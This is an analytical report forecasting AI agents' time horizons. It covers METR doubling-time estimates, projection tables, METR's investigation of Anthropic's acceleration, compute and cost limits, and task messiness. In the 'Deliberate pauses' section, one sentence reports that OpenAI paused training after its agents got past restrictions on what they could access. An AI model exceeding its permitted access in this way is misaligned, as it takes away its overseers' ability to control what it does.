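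Estimates of the doubling time range from under three months to about seven. Most come from METR, but Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) made their own in *The Customer Is the Builder*, which studies whether companies will start building software with AI agents instead of buying it. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of METR's published horizons, leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours.

| Data | Doubling time (interval) | Growth per year | Source |
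|---|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to 2025, TH1 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6x | METR |
| Models since 2023, TH1 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6x | METR |
| Models since 2023, TH1.1 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9x | METR |
| Models from 2023 to April 2026, TH1.1 | 129 days (102–154) | 7.1x | Malo and colleagues |
| Models since 2024, TH1 | 109 days | 10x | METR |
| Models since 2024, TH1.1 | 89 days | 17x | METR |
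| METR's chart before the November 2026 update | About 4 months | 8x | Newsroom America |
| Models up to autumn 2026, TH1.1 and TH2 | About 3.6 months | 10x | Faisal |

The first six figures are for the 50% horizon, and the last two presumably are too. METR calls 196 days seven months, though it is closer to six and a half.

Much of the spread comes from the choice of starting year. On TH1.1, the first version of GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had one of 320 minutes, so the horizon doubled every five months on average. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes. Starting from that version gives a doubling time of 3.8 months, because nearly the same growth took eight fewer months.

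Short windows also contain few models. METR's original report said the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, only six data points supported that estimate. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Five months later, METR's fit for all models since 2024 gave 109 days on the same suite, partly because it included models released after Greenblatt's post. Switching to the new suite shortened the doubling time by another 20 days. METR gave no interval for its estimate on either suite.

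Lee wrote in April 2026 that nobody knew whether the latest part of the acceleration was a statistical artifact. Some evidence from outside METR suggests that progress did speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools. Epoch AI warns that it had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML V2, so it could easily have missed a change there.

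For dates in the next year or two, a doubling time of about four months seems the best supported. It is close to the November figure and to the fit since 2023, which uses more models than the fit since 2024. The 89-day estimate depends heavily on a few models and on long tasks that nobody timed. The seven-month figure summarizes the whole period since 2019 fairly well but describes recent growth poorly.

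### Dates from Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, is the strongest model for which METR published a usable horizon on TH1.1. The table below starts from 16 hours at 50% success, the limit of what METR considers reliable, and from 3.1 hours at 80%, which Malo and colleagues took from METR's data. It uses the same doubling times for both success rates because METR has found that their trends are very similar.

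| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months (131 days) | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% | April 2026 | April 2026 | April 2026 |
| 40 hours at 50% | September 2026 | October 2026 | January 2027 |
| 167 hours at 50% | April 2027 | July 2027 | April 2028 |
| 16 hours at 80% | January 2027 | February 2027 | September 2027 |
| 40 hours at 80% | May 2027 | August 2027 | June 2028 |
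| 167 hours at 80% | January 2028 | May 2028 | August 2029 |

METR's actual estimate for the 50% horizon was 17.4 hours. Starting from this value would bring the 50% dates forward by two to four weeks, which is much less than the other uncertainties.

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% postpones each date by 2.4 doublings, or between eight and a half and 17 months. This is longer than the wait between a one-week and a one-month horizon at the same success rate, so a forecast of when agents will do multi-day work depends more on the success rate required than on whether the work takes a week or a month.

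Malo and colleagues arrive at later dates from much the same data. Their trend line through models since 2023 reaches 40 hours in December 2026 and 167 hours in September 2027. The line through models since 2019 reaches them in November 2027 and November 2028. At 80% success, the line since 2023 reaches 167 hours in September 2028 and a working year in January 2030, while the line since 2019 reaches them in August 2030 and August 2032.

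The difference arises because Malo and colleagues use the dates when their fitted lines cross each target, and Mythos Preview was well above both lines. Their dates imply a horizon for April 2026 of roughly 11 hours on the line fitted to data since 2023, and only four or five hours on the line fitted to data since 2019. METR had measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, so the line fitted to data since 2019 already underestimated the best agents before its forecast began.

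Starting from the newest model also has a drawback, because the model with the longest horizon is often one whose measurement came out a little too high, and the forecast carries that error forward. The fitted line averages out such random errors. The line since 2023 is a reasonable compromise, and its date for a one-month horizon is only two months later than the table's date for the same pace.

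### Testing the earliest dates against TH2

In the fastest column, the horizon reaches 40 hours in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and METR estimated in its November update that the best models have a horizon of about one working week, according to the report that Faisal relays. At face value, the horizon doubled 1.32 times in five months, or once every 3.8 months. At one doubling every seven months, it would not have reached this length until January 2027.

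But the 40 hours come from TH2 and the 16 hours from TH1.1. If TH2 raised Astra's horizon by 55%, as the move to TH1.1 did for GPT-5, the equivalent on TH1.1 would be about 26 hours. The horizon would then have doubled only 0.7 times since April, a rate of about one doubling every seven months. The TH2 result is therefore compatible with both the fastest and the slowest columns.

Benjamin Todd made an estimate that doesn't use TH2. According to Naam, Todd converted Anthropic's internal capability index into time horizons and concluded that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This agrees with METR's figure, but it assumes that the relationship between index scores and horizons holds beyond the range in which METR could measure it. Malo and colleagues do not extend METR's series with scores from newer benchmarks, including Epoch AI's capability index, because those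 benchmarks use different scales.

The forecast below starts from GPT-6 Astra. Its 80% horizon is assumed to be about seven hours, which makes the ratio between its two horizons roughly the same as Mythos Preview's.

| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours at 50% | April 2027 | June 2027 | November 2027 |
| 16 hours at 80% | January 2027 | February 2027 | May 2027 |
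| 40 hours at 80% | June 2027 | August 2027 | March 2028 |
| 167 hours at 80% | January 2028 | May 2028 | May 2029 |

The dates in the first two columns are within a month of the previous ones, while those in the last column are three to five months earlier. Forecasters who use too long a doubling time will have to bring all their dates forward repeatedly, as each new model exceeds their forecast.

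### What a constant gap costs

All these dates refer to benchmark tasks. Suppose that real work is k times harder, in the sense that an agent's horizon on real assignments is its benchmark horizon divided by k. To complete 40 hours of real work, the agent then needs a benchmark horizon of k × 40 hours. Since log₂(k × target ÷ current horizon) equals log₂(target ÷ current horizon) + log₂ k, the formula gains one extra term:

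delay = doubling time × log₂ k

The delay is the same for every target. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, which costs about 13 months if each takes four months.

| Gap between benchmark and real work | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10x | 12 months | 13 months | 23 months |
| 33x | 18 months | 20 months | 35 months |
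| 100x | 24 months | 27 months | 47 months |

Naam estimates a 33-fold gap at OpenAI and a 41-fold gap at Google between the companies' internal results and the horizons he derived from capability scores, both at 80% success. Errors in that derivation also affect the estimates. He grants that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, since even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings.

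At 50% success, the gap seems to be smaller. Fitting METR's logistic formula to OpenAI's October success rates of 46% and 35%, with typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours respectively, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours on the company's research tasks. The horizon on METR's tasks is 40 hours, which is 18 times as long and equivalent to a delay of 15 months at the recent pace. On this basis, agents would succeed at half of OpenAI's week-long research tasks from around January 2028.

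This date assumes that the gap stays constant. OpenAI's success rates for March, 23% and 13%, give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes by the same method. The horizon on OpenAI's real tasks would then have doubled roughly every five months, more slowly than the benchmark horizon, and the gap would have widened by almost half between March and October. If so, starting from 2.2 hours and using the five-month doubling time moves the date to about July 2028. Two pairs of estimated success rates are weak evidence for a trend, and Naam finds much slower progress at 80% success between June and October. Still, a widening gap affects a forecast more than a large but constant one, because the delay it adds grows with the distance to the target.

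### How earlier forecasts turned out

METR's March 2025 forecast is easy to reproduce. The leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 56 minutes on TH1. Reaching 167 hours required 7.5 more doublings. At seven months each, these would take until July 2029, which matches the paper's central estimate of mid-2029. Popular accounts such as Wizcazea's *Language models are doubling in power every 7 months* gave the date as 2030.

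The forecast now looks too slow. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, the best agents would have reached about six hours by September 2026, but METR reports around 40. Even if TH2 inflated that figure by 55%, the best agents would be about two doublings ahead of the forecast. A forecaster who had instead assumed a four-month doubling time, based on the hint of faster growth in 2024, would have predicted a one-month horizon for August 2027, close to the dates that follow from the newest models.

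Malo and colleagues checked this more systematically. They fitted the trend only to frontier models released before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent Claude Code, and compared the line with later frontier models. All eight later models had longer 50% horizons than predicted. The median ratio of measured to predicted horizon was 3.6, or about 1.8 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the typical model was about 13 months ahead of the trend.

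If the eight models had scattered randomly around the line, the chance of all of them landing above it would have been one in 256. The real chance is higher, because METR tested the models on largely the same tasks and their errors are related. Malo and colleagues also mention changes in the mix of tasks and the selection of models as possible explanations. Even so, the check gives good reason to doubt that the pre-2025 pace still applies, though it provides no direct evidence about the pace after April 2026, when their series ends.

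Forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, which could have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, which had just come out, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February, so the eight-hour figure was almost two doublings too high for August but only about six months early. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshot by more. As Naam describes it, by November 2026 agents would be completing tasks that take people months. METR's reported figure of one week is more than two doublings short of a single month.

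Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast early in 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest horizon, at about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end. A month after her forecast, following the 12-hour result for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering felt much too conservative. The November figure is at the top of her range, so her forecast was not badly wrong, but it was low even though she had assumed faster growth than the long-run trend.

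### Sampling error and uncertainty about the trend

The intervals around doubling times cover only sampling error, which is less than readers tend to assume. METR obtained its range of 107 to 161 days by resampling tasks and runs. Malo and colleagues instead resampled models 10,000 times, which captures how much the line depends on the particular models but leaves out the uncertainty about tasks. Both intervals measure how well the data determine a straight line, assuming that a straight line with one constant slope is correct.

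Uncertainty about the trend itself is larger. Across METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023, going from 40 to 167 hours would take seven to 11 months. METR's fits for different starting years give a range from six months (models since 2024) to 13 months (models since 2019). Malo and colleagues give an interval of April 2027 to February 2028 for a one-month horizon, but their alternative fit, which uses models since 2019, puts the date nine months after that interval ends.

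The shape of the curve is uncertain too. METR compared an exponential trend with a linear one and a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate keeps rising, and the exponential fitted much better. But the comparison only used models released up to March 2025, so it included almost none of the later acceleration. METR also rejects a logistic trend, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. It notes that a logistic curve looks exponential early on, so tiny differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of where growth will stop. The existing data therefore can't rule out a later slowdown, and measuring the same models more precisely would not help much.

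If growth continues at roughly the rates seen so far, a range from spring 2027 to spring 2028 seems reasonable for a one-month horizon at 50% success on METR's tasks. This range is wider than the published interval because it allows for a return to seven months per doubling. The dates for real work are later and much less certain, since they also depend on how large the gap is between METR's tasks and real work, and whether it is still growing.

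## Reasons the trend could speed up or slow down

METR's chart shows that time horizons have doubled at a fairly steady rate, but not why. Extending the trend assumes that the unknown cause will last. For multi-day work, it doesn't have to last long. On METR's tasks, a one-month horizon is about two doublings beyond the one-week horizon of the best models, or seven and a half months away at the recent pace. Arguments for faster or slower growth matter to the forecast only to the extent that they change how long those doublings will take.

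### How fewer errors become longer horizons

The simplest explanation is that agents make fewer errors per step. If every step has the same small chance P of a fatal error, as in Ord's constant-hazard model, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69 / P steps, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The table assumes that each step takes a person ten minutes.

| Fatal errors per step | Steps completed half the time | 50% horizon |
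|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 6 hours |
| 1% | 69 | 12 hours |
| 0.5% | 138 | 23 hours |
| 0.25% | 277 | 46 hours |

On this account, horizons grow exponentially as long as the error rate keeps falling by the same percentage each month. For horizons to double every 3.6 months, the error rate must fall by about 18% a month, which is a tenfold drop over a year.

Practice could produce such a steady fall. An agent is more likely to get a step right if its training included many similar steps. In many industries, costs drop by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles, a pattern known as Wright's law. Errors might fall with training data D in the same way:

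P = c × D^(−α)

Here c is a constant and α determines how much extra data helps. The horizon is then proportional to D^α. If developers double their data every two months and α is 0.5, the horizon doubles every four months. The trend on METR's chart would continue as long as developers could keep multiplying the relevant data and the computing power to train on it, and would slow when they no longer could.

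The argument doesn't require a constant error rate. If the error rate falls during a task as Hamilton estimated (k = 0.6), cutting it by a third at every point is enough to double the horizon. A bigger weakness is that some errors may not become rarer with practice. If one step in 500 needed something that the training data didn't teach, the horizon for tasks made of ten-minute steps could never exceed about 58 hours, however good the agent became at the other steps. Even an agent near that limit would have appeared to be on trend until recently. Outsiders can't easily check for such gaps, because they don't know how much data of each kind went into a model.

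### The argument for unlimited horizons

People can finish tasks of almost any length if they have enough time, so an AI that could do everything people can would seem to have no limit on its time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if anyone builds such an AI, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. METR calls this a good argument in its January note.

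The argument that an AI's time horizon could become infinite depends on how human failures are counted. METR measured a horizon of about 1.5 hours for its paid workers, so an AI exactly as good as those workers would have the same horizon. Even if that figure is far too low, skilled people sometimes fail at year-long projects, and an AI that failed equally often would have a long but finite horizon. The argument is more convincing for an AI that repairs its mistakes as fast as it makes them, because making a task longer would then add little risk of failure.

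The AI Futures Project's model for forecasting AI milestones allows time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. Its "doubling difficulty growth factor" sets how hard each doubling of the horizon is compared with the one before. At a value of 1, all doublings are equally hard, and below 1, they get easier. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the last, with d below 1, then infinitely many doublings take a total of T / (1 − d) months.

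The table applies this to a 40-hour horizon whose next doubling takes 3.6 months. Its figures are based on the assumption that AI research continues at the same pace, so a doubling that is half as hard takes half as long.

| Difficulty of each doubling relative to the last | One-month horizon | One-year horizon | Unlimited horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.6 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| 0.9 | 7.0 months | 16 months | 3 years |
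| 1 | 7.4 months | 20 months | Never |
| 1.1 | 7.8 months | 26 months | Never |

Across the whole table, the factor moves the date of a one-month horizon by only about five weeks, but it matters much more for later milestones. According to METR's January note, changing this factor alone can move the model's date for the first Automated Coder, an AI that takes over the programming work, anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

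There is little data for estimating how much shorter each doubling is than the last. If each doubling since GPT-4 had taken about 7% less time than the one before, the doubling time would have fallen from seven months to roughly its present level, but a single change of pace in 2024 would look much the same. The acceleration so far therefore doesn't show that doublings are getting easier. When Epoch AI compared possible trends, two separate straight lines fitted best across three of its metrics, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in text before answering) and one for all other models. Several curves that bend upwards also fitted individual metrics well.

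In November 2026 the forecasters behind the model moved their predicted dates much earlier, mainly because of METR's investigation of Anthropic. The newsletter author thezvi quotes one of them, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Lifland's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can take over AI research, moved from about 2030 to 2027. Everyone who wrote the update thought such a system would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the project, had put the chance of so much acceleration at about 4%. thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is less likely than not.

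These forecasts are for more demanding milestones than the Automated Coder, so they don't settle where its date falls between 2028 and 2050. They rest on judgment about research speed as well as on the horizon chart. The forecasters estimated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario, although agents' task lengths were behind it.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

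From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and published their report on 5 November. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used to train models, internal surveys and records of code. METR staff also held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to thezvi.

On the main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. AP quotes METR as finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it. The result depends on models the public can't use. The Indian Express lists three that finished training between July and October, and thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could still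 argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos rather than a lasting change of pace.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the effects of the different causes add up, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR thought causes other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

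Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In July, Kwa (2026) had tried to estimate the gain from the amount of code written instead. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If that code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models implied that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's output. Other METR staff disagreed, and the estimate could be too high if agents write longer code than people do for the same result.

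Readers can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and METR says the company removed most of what METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and help other developers go faster. Many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Donations fund METR, which takes no payment from AI companies for its work but receives free access to their models. METR also contradicted Anthropic by saying that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown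 calls, research group says*.

The index may overstate the change because it covers tasks that are easy to verify and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. A company that is behind its rivals can improve faster than the frontier for a while just by catching up.

If the entire frontier moved 1.9 times as fast from now on, the horizon would double about every 1.9 months, and a one-month horizon would arrive in four months instead of seven and a half. At 1.3 times the pace, it would arrive in under six months, and at three times, in about two and a half. These estimates are probably too short, since the recent doubling time must already include some of the speed-up. However, the horizon chart shows no such speed-up. The latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is no shorter than METR's earlier estimates for models released in 2024 and 2025. This could be because the chart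 leaves out the unreleased models, or because METR had trouble measuring the strongest models of 2026. Until those models appear on the chart, a forecast that assumes a two-month doubling time goes well beyond the evidence.

Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people and had so far made few fully autonomous contributions. The speedup therefore isn't evidence that agents already do multi-day research alone, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more.

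### Rising inputs as a rival explanation

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Naam, who summarizes their analysis, adds that it does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

This partly conflicts with METR's conclusions. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. But a company can also spend more on researchers, data, or computing power for experiments, and any of these could speed up progress even if training compute kept growing at its earlier rate. METR had figures on headcount and several kinds of computing, but because of redactions, others can't use them to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from spending.

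In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered similar explanations for Mythos's lead after its release. The lead might be a fluke, Anthropic might have caught up after lagging on Epoch's index, or the company might have raised training compute by an unusually large amount. A large compute increase would have brought forward progress that was due later anyway, so the next models would improve more slowly. Todd proposed checking whether Mythos's 80% horizon was around six hours, as it should be if the model continued the pattern of other benchmark results. That would amount to six months of progress in two. METR's data gave 3.1 hours, about one doubling short. This counts against a sudden speed-up in spring 2026, though a single 80% horizon is too noisy to rule one out.

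Whether faster research by AI or rising spending drives the trend makes little difference to the forecast of a one-month horizon in 2027, provided that spending keeps growing for another year. After that, the two explanations lead to different forecasts. AI that speeds up research can help produce a successor that speeds it up further, whereas growth driven by spending slows once companies can no longer raise their budgets at the same rate.

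### Reinforcement learning catching up

The most specific reason to expect a slowdown concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and the growth of METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

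Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, so companies could increase it much faster than their total computing power. Suppose it uses 10% of all training compute and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows fourfold. Its share rises to 25% after one year and 63% after two, and reaches 100% after two and a half. From then on, it can't grow faster than the total.

If the horizon grew in proportion to the compute used for reinforcement learning, which is only a guess, the effect on the forecast would be:

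| Yearly growth in reinforcement-learning compute | Doubling time of the horizon | From 40 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 4x | 6 months | 12 months |
| 2x | 12 months | 25 months |
| 1.5x | 21 months | 42 months |

A return to fourfold growth would delay a one-month horizon by about five months. A fall to 1.5x would delay it by almost three years. That might happen if companies had already bought most of the available chips and depended on better ones for further growth.

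Early in 2026 some forecasters expected this slowdown to begin that year or the next, but it hadn't shown up in METR's figures by November. METR also saw no important limits on algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments that would hold back progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it changed its view several times during the investigation and isn't confident in the conclusion. The cause of the 2024 acceleration is uncertain too, because developers started using more computing power per answer in the same few months. The slowdown remains plausible, but it would probably come too late to affect the arrival of a one-month horizon at 50% success much. It is a more serious risk for the same horizon at 80%, which is over a year away even at the recent pace.

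### Chips, power and the cost of each run

Total computing power for AI can't keep growing at its recent rate forever either. The world's supply has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, or about fivefold a year, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Much of that growth drew on existing resources. Chip factories were making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games, and could switch production to AI quickly. Developers also had vast amounts of digital text to train on. Second Thoughts expects some of these advantages to run out eventually.

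Developers can use such reserves only once. Further growth requires new chip factories, data centres and power supplies, which take years to build. Those lead times make a sudden stop less likely in the short run, since much of the capacity for 2027 must already be under construction. If total compute grew only twofold a year, growth in reinforcement learning compute would eventually slow to the same rate, and the third row of the table would apply.

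The cost of running an agent (inference cost) could limit real-world use even if METR's chart keeps rising. Toby Ord has argued that much of the recent progress comes from using more computing power when the model runs, rather than from better training. A company that gets a longer horizon by letting the model reason for longer has to pay for the extra reasoning on every task.

Suppose a person costs $50 an hour and an agent costs $5 for a one-hour task. If the agent's cost doubled each time the task length doubled, it would stay at a tenth of the person's. In the invented figures below, the agent's cost triples with each doubling instead.

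| Task length | Person | One agent run | Runs per success at 50%, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $400 | $135 | $270 |
| 16 hours | $800 | $405 | $810 |
| 40 hours | $2,000 | $1,730 | $3,460 |
| 167 hours | $8,350 | $16,700 | $33,300 |

At a 50% success rate, the agent would lose its price advantage at about two days of work, even without counting the cost of checking. Cheaper computing would extend that advantage to longer tasks. If prices halved every year, an agent that cost four times as much as a person would match the person's cost after two years, so agents would become useful at that horizon two years after the date projected from the chart.

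Real costs for long tasks are harder to find. METR's limit of $10,000 per run in the NanoGPT experiment also had to cover computing that any researcher would have needed. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. If he is even roughly right, AI companies could achieve results long before most customers could afford to reproduce them.

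### Training on tasks that a program can grade

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can tell whether an attempt succeeded. METR also needs automatic grading for most of its tests. In its January note, METR points out that developers can train on any task a program can grade, and that they train heavily on such tasks. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than the developers' own, which is hard.

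The benchmark trend has some protection against a shortage of data. Text from the internet may run out, but developers can generate new programming and maths exercises for as long as they can pay for the computing. For other kinds of work, they have to collect examples or find people to judge the results, so progress could stay fast on METR's tasks and slow down on much of the work that people want to delegate.

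If horizons doubled every 3.6 months on gradable tasks and every seven months on other work, the ratio between the two horizons would triple each year. The forecast date for a one-month benchmark horizon would stay the same, but reaching a one-month horizon on other work would take more than 14 months, even from the same starting point. OpenAI's figures from its own researchers' assignments are tentative evidence of slower growth on real work, though the size of the difference is very uncertain.

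### Deliberate pauses

Companies can also choose to slow down. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and paused more in September, after its agents got past restrictions on what they could access. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

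A pause would delay a forecast by at most its own length. At the recent pace, a two-week pause would leave the horizon about 9% shorter than it would otherwise have been, a difference far too small for METR to detect. A six-month pause by every leading company would delay a one-month horizon by six months, but a pause by one company would barely affect the trend if its rivals were close behind. An agreement to halve the pace would cause more delay the longer it lasted. The wait for a one-month horizon would grow from 7.5 months to 15, and the wait for a one-year horizon from 20 months to 40.

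So far there is more discussion of pacing AI development than evidence of it. Thezvi's *AI #197* reports that by early December, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and proposed a way to track progress in its underlying models, and Amodei had published a second essay with proposals for legislation. METR's chart uses release dates, so a company that trained at full speed but held back its models would appear to have slowed down, and the time horizon would seem to jump when it released them.

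## Messy tasks and work that is hard to score

In a real job, a developer may have to fix a payment system while customers are using it, with vague instructions and a manager who decides at the end whether the result is good enough. METR's tasks leave out most of these difficulties. If agents are worse at messy work than at clean tasks by a constant factor, they will do messy multi-day work later than METR's chart suggests. If they also improve more slowly at it, the chart can't be used to predict when they will do it.

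### What the test tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues name several differences between their task suite and real work. A program can score every task, which restricts the form of the answer and leaves little need for judgment about what a good answer would look like. No task involves other autonomous agents, so the agent never has to coordinate or compete with them. Few tasks require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. The environment also mostly stays the same until the agent changes it.

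Some of these gaps are hard to avoid. A fair test needs clear instructions, but real assignments are hard partly because their instructions are unclear. Naam argues that mechanical scoring biases benchmarks towards well-defined tasks, even within computer science.

The choice of tasks may also affect how fast agents seem to improve. In its January note, METR says it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. Work that looks out of reach for a decade is therefore less likely to be included, so progress on the suite could be faster than progress on work in general.

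### The 16 messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much such differences matter. They listed 16 "messiness" factors that they expected to make real work harder for agents than the tasks in their study. The table illustrates each factor with an invented example about adding refunds to an online shop's software.

| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| The task comes from real life | The shop needs the refunds, and nobody made the job up as a test |
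| A resource is limited | The bank allows only 20 trial payments |
| Starting again is hard | A trial payment changes the account for good |
| Irreversible mistakes are possible | The software can send money to the wrong person |
| The environment changes by itself | New orders arrive during the work |
| The effect of an action is hard to isolate | Complaints fall after the change, but the holiday rush has also ended |
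| Scoring is not purely automatic | A senior developer decides whether the code is acceptable |
| The solution must cover unstated cases | Refunds must also work in foreign currencies |
| Nobody spells out the scoring | The request is to "make refunds less annoying" |
| Others exploit weak solutions | Fraudsters look for a way to collect a refund twice |
| The task comes with no means of checking | The shop has no tests for its payment code |
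| Real-time coordination | A colleague is moving the database at the same moment |
| The agent must modify itself | It has to build itself a new tool first |
| The agent must improve its skills | It has to master an unfamiliar payment system |
| The agent must look for information | The rule on gift cards is in an old email |
| The situation is new | The bank launched its system last week |

METR scored each HCAST and RE-Bench task from 0 to 16 by counting how many of the factors were present. It left out the single-step SWAA tasks. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. By comparison, METR thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

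The score is crude because it gives every feature the same weight. A task gets one point for a possible irreversible mistake, which could ruin a company, and one point for a missing set of tests, which might only add an afternoon of work. Raters also have to decide how scarce a resource must be before it counts as limited. The score can still show whether agents do worse on tasks with more of these features.

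### Lower success at the same length

For each task, METR compared the agents' success rate with the rate that the task's length predicted. Each extra point on the messiness score lowered success by about eight percentage points, and the score explained roughly a quarter of the variation that length did not (R² ≈ 0.25). These results are dated, since the newest models in the analysis are from early 2025.

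Failed runs by GPT-4 and o1 fit the same pattern. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents still struggled without clear feedback or when they had to look for relevant information. An agent fixing a failing test learns within seconds whether its change worked, but to find the gift card rule, it first has to realize that such a rule might exist.

An eight-point drop near a 50% success rate divides the odds of success by about 1.4. The table applies this factor to an agent with a 40-hour horizon on tasks of average messiness, assuming a slope of 1 and one doubling every 3.6 months.

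| Messiness score | Success on 40-hour tasks | 50% horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (METR's average) | 50% | 40 hours | None |
| 8 (METR's messiest tasks) | 17% | 8.5 hours | 8 months |
| 12 (a typical research paper) | 5% | 2.3 hours | 15 months |
| 15 (a very messy paper) | 2% | 52 minutes | 20 months |

The last two rows go far beyond METR's data, and a flatter slope would make every delay longer. The third row is close to the 2.2-hour horizon implied by OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks. This may be a coincidence, since nobody has published messiness scores for those tasks.

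A constant penalty for messy tasks only delays the arrival of multi-day unsupervised work. Even a very large penalty delays it by less than two years at the recent pace of growth.

### Whether agents improve as fast on messy work

A difference in the rate of improvement would be much more serious. Suppose that an agent's horizon is now two hours on messy work and 40 hours on clean tasks. If the horizon on messy work doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 40 hours in 16 months. If it doubled every seven months, that would take two and a half years, and if it doubled every year, more than four years. If it stopped growing at ten hours, it would never reach 40, and the benchmark chart would not show the difference.

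Kwa and colleagues at METR split their tasks into a cleaner and a messier group and plotted the success rates of models released since 2023. Models succeeded less often on the messier tasks, but their success rates rose at a similar rate in both groups, with no sign of a plateau in the messier one. This is evidence against the simplest sceptical view, that agents are improving only at tidy exercises.

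The comparison is a weak test of the forecast, though. The average messiness score was 3.2 and the maximum was 8, so many tasks in the messier group must have been fairly clean. Going from a few messiness factors to several didn't noticeably slow progress, but a two-week project with a dozen of them is outside the range of the data.

A program scored every task in the suite, and none involved working with other agents, so the data can't show how human judgment of the result or interaction with other agents affects the rate of improvement. These may well be the factors that matter most in long projects, where people depend on one another and disagree about what counts as finished.

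The comparison is also limited because few of its models had much reinforcement learning, which developers only began to use heavily in late 2024. If this training helps more with clean tasks than with messy ones, most of the difference would have appeared after METR's data ended.

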